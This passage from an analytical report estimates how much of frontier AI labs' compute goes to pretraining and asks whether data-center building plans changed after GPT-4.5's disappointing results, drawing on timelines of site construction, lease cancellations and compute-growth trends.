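| Part of the other research compute that serves pretraining | Pretraining's share of research compute | Share of all compute if research takes 50% | Share of all compute if research takes 70% |
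|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| A quarter | 33% | 16% | 23% |
| Half | 55% | 28% | 39% |
| Three-quarters | 78% | 39% | 54% |

Even the first row overstates pretraining's share, because it counts final runs as pure pretraining. That was nearly true in 2024, when Epoch AI put RL for OpenAI's reasoning models at 1% to 30% of their base models' compute. It isn't true of a model like Grok 4, where RL took about half of the training compute. Final runs probably also took a smaller share of research compute in 2025. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute that year, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI spent the same $500 million on final runs as before, they took under 6% of that total.

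The wide count is the right way to judge whether a lab still believes in pretraining, because a lab that has given up on better base models stops paying for experiments on them. It is less useful for explaining gigawatt sites, because most experiments fit in a single building, or a small part of one, and labs can run them wherever they have spare chips.

### A range for pretraining's share

Final pretraining runs probably take between 2% and 10% of a frontier lab's compute over a year. The bottom of that range is Astra's possible 2% of the 2026 budget, and OpenAI's 7% in 2024 is near the top. Including the experiments, failed runs and synthetic data that serve pretraining raises the share to somewhere between 10% and 40%. The low end assumes that research takes 40% of all compute, as in OpenAI's plan for its Rubin chips, and that a quarter of research compute serves pretraining. The high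 end assumes that research takes 70%, as in 2024, and that a little over half of it serves pretraining. The fractions of research compute that serve pretraining are judgments, and a lab that has shifted heavily toward RL could fall below the range.

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute, which would reduce every share for OpenAI by a fifth.

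Even if final training runs kept a constant share of compute spending, they would grow with the budget. After $50 billion in 2026, OpenAI's July presentation implies spending of about $200 billion a year from 2027 through 2030. At the 2024 share of 7%, final runs would receive $14 billion a year. At $2 per GPU-hour and 30% utilization, that would buy about 7.5e27 FLOP, three times what the entire Abilene site could do in 90 days. A lab that expected no return from larger pretraining runs would let the share fall.

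Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring better data. Totals alone, such as Anthropic's $8.9 billion expense for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), don't help much with this question. A lab could narrow the range by publishing the chip-hours it used for pretraining, RL, experiments and inference, with the same definitions every year. It would also have to report large runs that never led to a product. If labs won't publish that much, the chip-hours for pretraining one flagship model would still help, because outsiders already know roughly how much compute the labs have in total. For Astra, OpenAI would need to publish little more than the number of days its chips spent on pretraining.

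## Whether building plans changed after GPT-4.5

Labs rarely disclose what they run on their chips, but the dates of their building decisions are mostly public. If weak results had made a lab lose faith in larger pretraining runs, it would probably have cut or delayed its biggest sites soon after seeing them. Labs saw their own results months before the public did.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI planned GPT-4.5 around a cluster it already expected. In a conversation summarized in Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a team member said the project had begun about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming.

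By late summer 2024, GPT-4.5, then called Orion, was doing badly on coding questions it hadn't trained on, according to a Bloomberg story NDTV carried that November. People at the companies also told Bloomberg that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it improved by less than its size and cost warranted. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* cites a December Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had done at least two large runs for Orion, at around half a billion dollars each, and both had disappointed its researchers.

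GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 let people outside OpenAI judge the model. Altman had already announced that it would be OpenAI's last non-chain-of-thought model. The system card published with it described it as "not a frontier model", but OpenAI deleted that line within hours (Fortune, 2025).

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April and July 2023 | Microsoft clears land for the two Fairwater sites | Started |
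| May 2024 | Work begins at Abilene | Started |
| Late summer 2024 | Orion falls short in OpenAI's tests | Labs learn |
| From about September 2024 | Microsoft walks away from pending leases | Dropped |
| November 2024 | Press reports weak results at three labs | Public hears |
| December 2024 | Meta clears land for Hyperion | Started |
| December 2024 | Microsoft pauses later phases in Wisconsin | Delayed |
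| January 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate | Announced |
| February 27, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | Public learns |
| February 28, 2025 | xAI clears land for Colossus 2 | Started |
| April 2025 | Microsoft pauses a $1 billion project in Ohio | Delayed |
| April 2025 | Meta raises its spending plan | Enlarged |
| June 2025 | Meta clears land for the Prometheus tents | Started |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | |
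| Third quarter 2025 to first quarter 2026 | Work begins at six more Stargate sites | Started |
| October 2025 | Anthropic agrees to use up to a million TPUs | Signed |
| By April 2026 | OpenAI gives up the Abilene expansion | Dropped |
| April 2026 | Anthropic signs with Amazon for up to 5 GW | Signed |
| July 2026 | Meta expands Hyperion to 5 GW | Enlarged |

OpenAI started the six Stargate sites that followed Abilene after it released GPT-4.5. Those six account for about 8.4 of the 9.6 gigawatts planned for the program's US sites. OpenAI had announced the program a month before the release, but by then it had known about Orion's poor results for several months. Anthropic signed for its TPUs about a year after the trouble with 3.5 Opus.

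OpenAI's experience with Orion also weakened the case for building bigger pretraining sites. Bloomberg's sources blamed the model's weak coding partly on a shortage of code to train on, which more chips would not fix. OpenAI was hiring programmers and mathematicians to write new material, but the Journal calculated that even a thousand full-time writers would need months to produce a billion tokens. GPT-4 had trained on an estimated 13 trillion.

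### Microsoft's cancelled leases

Microsoft is the builder most likely to have changed its plans. In a February note, the brokerage TD Cowen said Microsoft had voided US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" and let more than a gigawatt of preliminary agreements expire (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). In March, TD Cowen said Microsoft had walked away from 2 gigawatts of pending leases in six months, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*.

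Six months before that note, in late September 2024, Orion had just produced poor results. Microsoft probably knew about them, since it was OpenAI's largest investor and had expected to see the model by the middle of that year.

TD Cowen's explanation of Microsoft's motive changed, however. It first suspected that Microsoft had more capacity than it needed. Three days later it attributed the change to OpenAI's move toward other suppliers such as Oracle. In March it mainly cited Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training, though it still saw signs of oversupply. In *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center* (O'Brien, 2025), Craig Ellis, an analyst at B. Riley Securities, said that OpenAI was prioritizing increasingly advanced systems and that Microsoft may not have been heading in the same direction. The two companies had changed their contract in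 January so that OpenAI could build its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models".

If the March explanation is right, Microsoft refused to pay for larger training runs that OpenAI still wanted. That would be evidence of how willing Microsoft was to depend on one customer, but only weak evidence about pretraining. *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu, 2025) reports that Google took over the capacity Microsoft gave up abroad and Meta took over what it gave up in the United States.

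The amounts were also small for Microsoft. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* put Microsoft's leased power at around 20 gigawatts. The voided leases were about 1% of that, and the 2 gigawatts of abandoned deals would have added about 10%. Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion that year.

The pause in Wisconsin is stronger evidence that plans changed, because it delayed a site Microsoft had designed for very large training runs. But Microsoft has since resumed work there. Stopping the Ohio project cost little because it was at an early stage, on farmland Microsoft already owned.

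### A smaller model and bigger sites

Most builders continued with their plans, but OpenAI trained a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 was probably the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Each full generation had previously used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, and continuing that pattern would have required roughly 2e27 FLOP for GPT-5.

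Epoch AI's explanation starts with the return on each extra dollar. It estimates that reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for a given result roughly tenfold, though the estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. In its example, a lab that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can triple the post-training for another $4 million or triple the pretraining for another $400 million. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training helped at least as much, so any lab would do that first, even if larger pretraining runs still worked well.

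Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs were scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL that cost $2 million when o1 was released in September 2024 would have cost $200 million, as much as pretraining, by around May 2025. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which used roughly equal compute for RL and pretraining.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but each rollout and experiment takes more time and compute on such a large model. OpenAI also needed good tasks, which take time to design, and it was in a hurry because people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023 and Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which from OpenAI's perspective was "a big disaster".

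Large clusters weren't ready either. You put the minimum for a run of 1e27 FLOP at 200,000 GPUs and probably more, and according to Transformer, only Colossus was big enough. OpenAI had already needed more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and Abilene's first building opened a month after GPT-5 came out. The lack of large clusters explains why OpenAI didn't train something far larger than GPT-4.5, but not why GPT-5 was smaller, since OpenAI had already found enough chips for GPT-4.5. The cost of rollouts and the shortage of time explain that better.

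In Epoch AI's account, the scaling of pretraining was only postponed, and the data centers made sense as preparation for it. OpenAI had made a similar point at GPT-4.5's launch, when it wrote that pretraining and reasoning "will complement each other".

### Other reasons to keep building

The building could have continued for reasons that require less confidence in pretraining. They imply different things about what a lab should have bought.

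| Explanation | Site size | Network | Contract length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger runs are only postponed | Single sites keep growing, beyond any past run | Joins the whole site, perhaps several sites | Long, because the lab expects several generations of runs |
| Plans were fixed too early to change | Old sites finish, optional phases disappear, few new giants start | Follows the designs of 2023 and 2024 | Old contracts run on, new ones are short |
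| RL and inference took over | Total capacity grows, with less need for it to be in one place | Fast inside racks, thinner between buildings | Follows revenue forecasts, so long if demand looks safe |
| Fear of falling behind | Tracks what rivals announce | General-purpose, to keep every option open | Short, with rights to leave or sublet |

Plans fixed before GPT-4.5 explain the least of the building that followed. They could account for Abilene and the first Fairwater buildings, but most of the capacity in the timeline came later. Microsoft and OpenAI also showed that builders could drop hundreds of megawatts, or gigawatts, of planned capacity when they wanted to.

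The case for RL and inference was already familiar when GPT-4.5 came out. In November 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) quoted Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, as saying that reasoning models would move the industry from "massive pre-training clusters toward inference clouds", meaning servers spread over many places. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was partly attributing demand for Blackwell chips to a "second scaling law" for models that think longer. Both were right that inference would grow, and RL and inference explain Anthropic's combination of long contracts and modest training runs better than anything else does.

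Individual sites kept growing, though, which doesn't follow from Sonya Huang's forecast. In late 2025, the 13 large US data centers that Epoch AI then tracked held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. Most AI computing evidently took place at smaller sites, so a lab that wanted only inference could have managed without a giant site. But one large power connection may be quicker to arrange than ten small ones, which is a reason to concentrate chips regardless of what they run.

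Fear of falling behind is the hardest explanation to test. Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, owed much of its improvement to pretraining, and The Information suggested this might particularly worry Altman because OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining. That could help explain why OpenAI returned to larger base models in 2026, but it can't explain sites that were under construction before Gemini 3 appeared. SpaceX's short lease to Anthropic, by contrast, suggests that SpaceX wanted to keep its options open.

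A lab that fears a rival's larger training run must still think the run might work. It differs from a confident lab mainly in thinking success is less likely, and it would bargain harder for a way out of its building commitments.

### The record for the largest site

If GPT-4.5 had discouraged builders as a group, the largest site should have grown more slowly afterward. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site doubled about every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. The last column below projects that trend forward from Colossus 1's 100,000 chips in September 2024.

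| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 630,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 | 830,000 |
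| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 | 1,330,000 |

Amazon built the New Carlisle site in Indiana for Anthropic. Epoch AI also listed Prometheus as the record holder twice in the first half of 2026, but has since lowered its estimates for that site, so those entries are left out here.

Electric power shows the same pattern. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, about 40% more each year if both trends are right. Colossus 1 had 278 megawatts in February 2025, and doubling every ten months from there would give about 1,160 megawatts by November 2026. The largest site now, New Carlisle, has 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about seven weeks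 behind the trend, too little to count as a break.

This test can miss recent changes in plans because sites take time to build. Colossus 2 took 16 months to pass a gigawatt and Abilene took 30, so some changes that builders made to their plans in early 2025 wouldn't show until 2027. The plans for those later years also look close to the trend. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to open with 4.1 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, when the seven-month trend would reach about 5.2 million, which puts Hyperion about ten weeks behind.

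The record also covers only the most ambitious builder at each moment. Microsoft's pause does not appear in it because Amazon and xAI were still building.

### How the forecasts of late 2025 stand

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, also reports Aidan Clark's statement that OpenAI pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs, so the pretraining run was probably larger too, and the training was probably not mostly RL.

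Epoch AI also expected compute to return, perhaps briefly, to its old growth trend. There is little public evidence that it has. Astra's chips could have done about 28 times GPT-4's compute in 90 days, whereas two successive 100-fold increases would have meant 10,000 times. In July 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and a 90-day pretraining run for Astra would total 5.8e26. The largest known run therefore grew by perhaps a fifth between July 2025 and September 2026, while the largest site grew almost fourfold. Undisclosed runs at Google or Anthropic could narrow that gap.

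You's forecast was that no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would appear until 2027. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no lab has announced one. Labs seldom publish their training compute, so a run of that size could already have happened, and xAI's unreleased Grok 5 is an obvious candidate.

In You's forecast, chip supply was the expected obstacle, but it grew faster than training runs did. At 30% utilization, the Atlanta site as of October 2025 could have done a 1e27 FLOP run in about 100 days, finishing by early 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft, its likely users, evidently had better uses for it or weren't ready for such a run. Anthropic's next frontier model may be the first clear test of You's predicted date for a run that large. If Nesov's guess of 1.5e27 FLOP is right, the run that Anthropic postponed in November would pass 1e27 FLOP in 2027.
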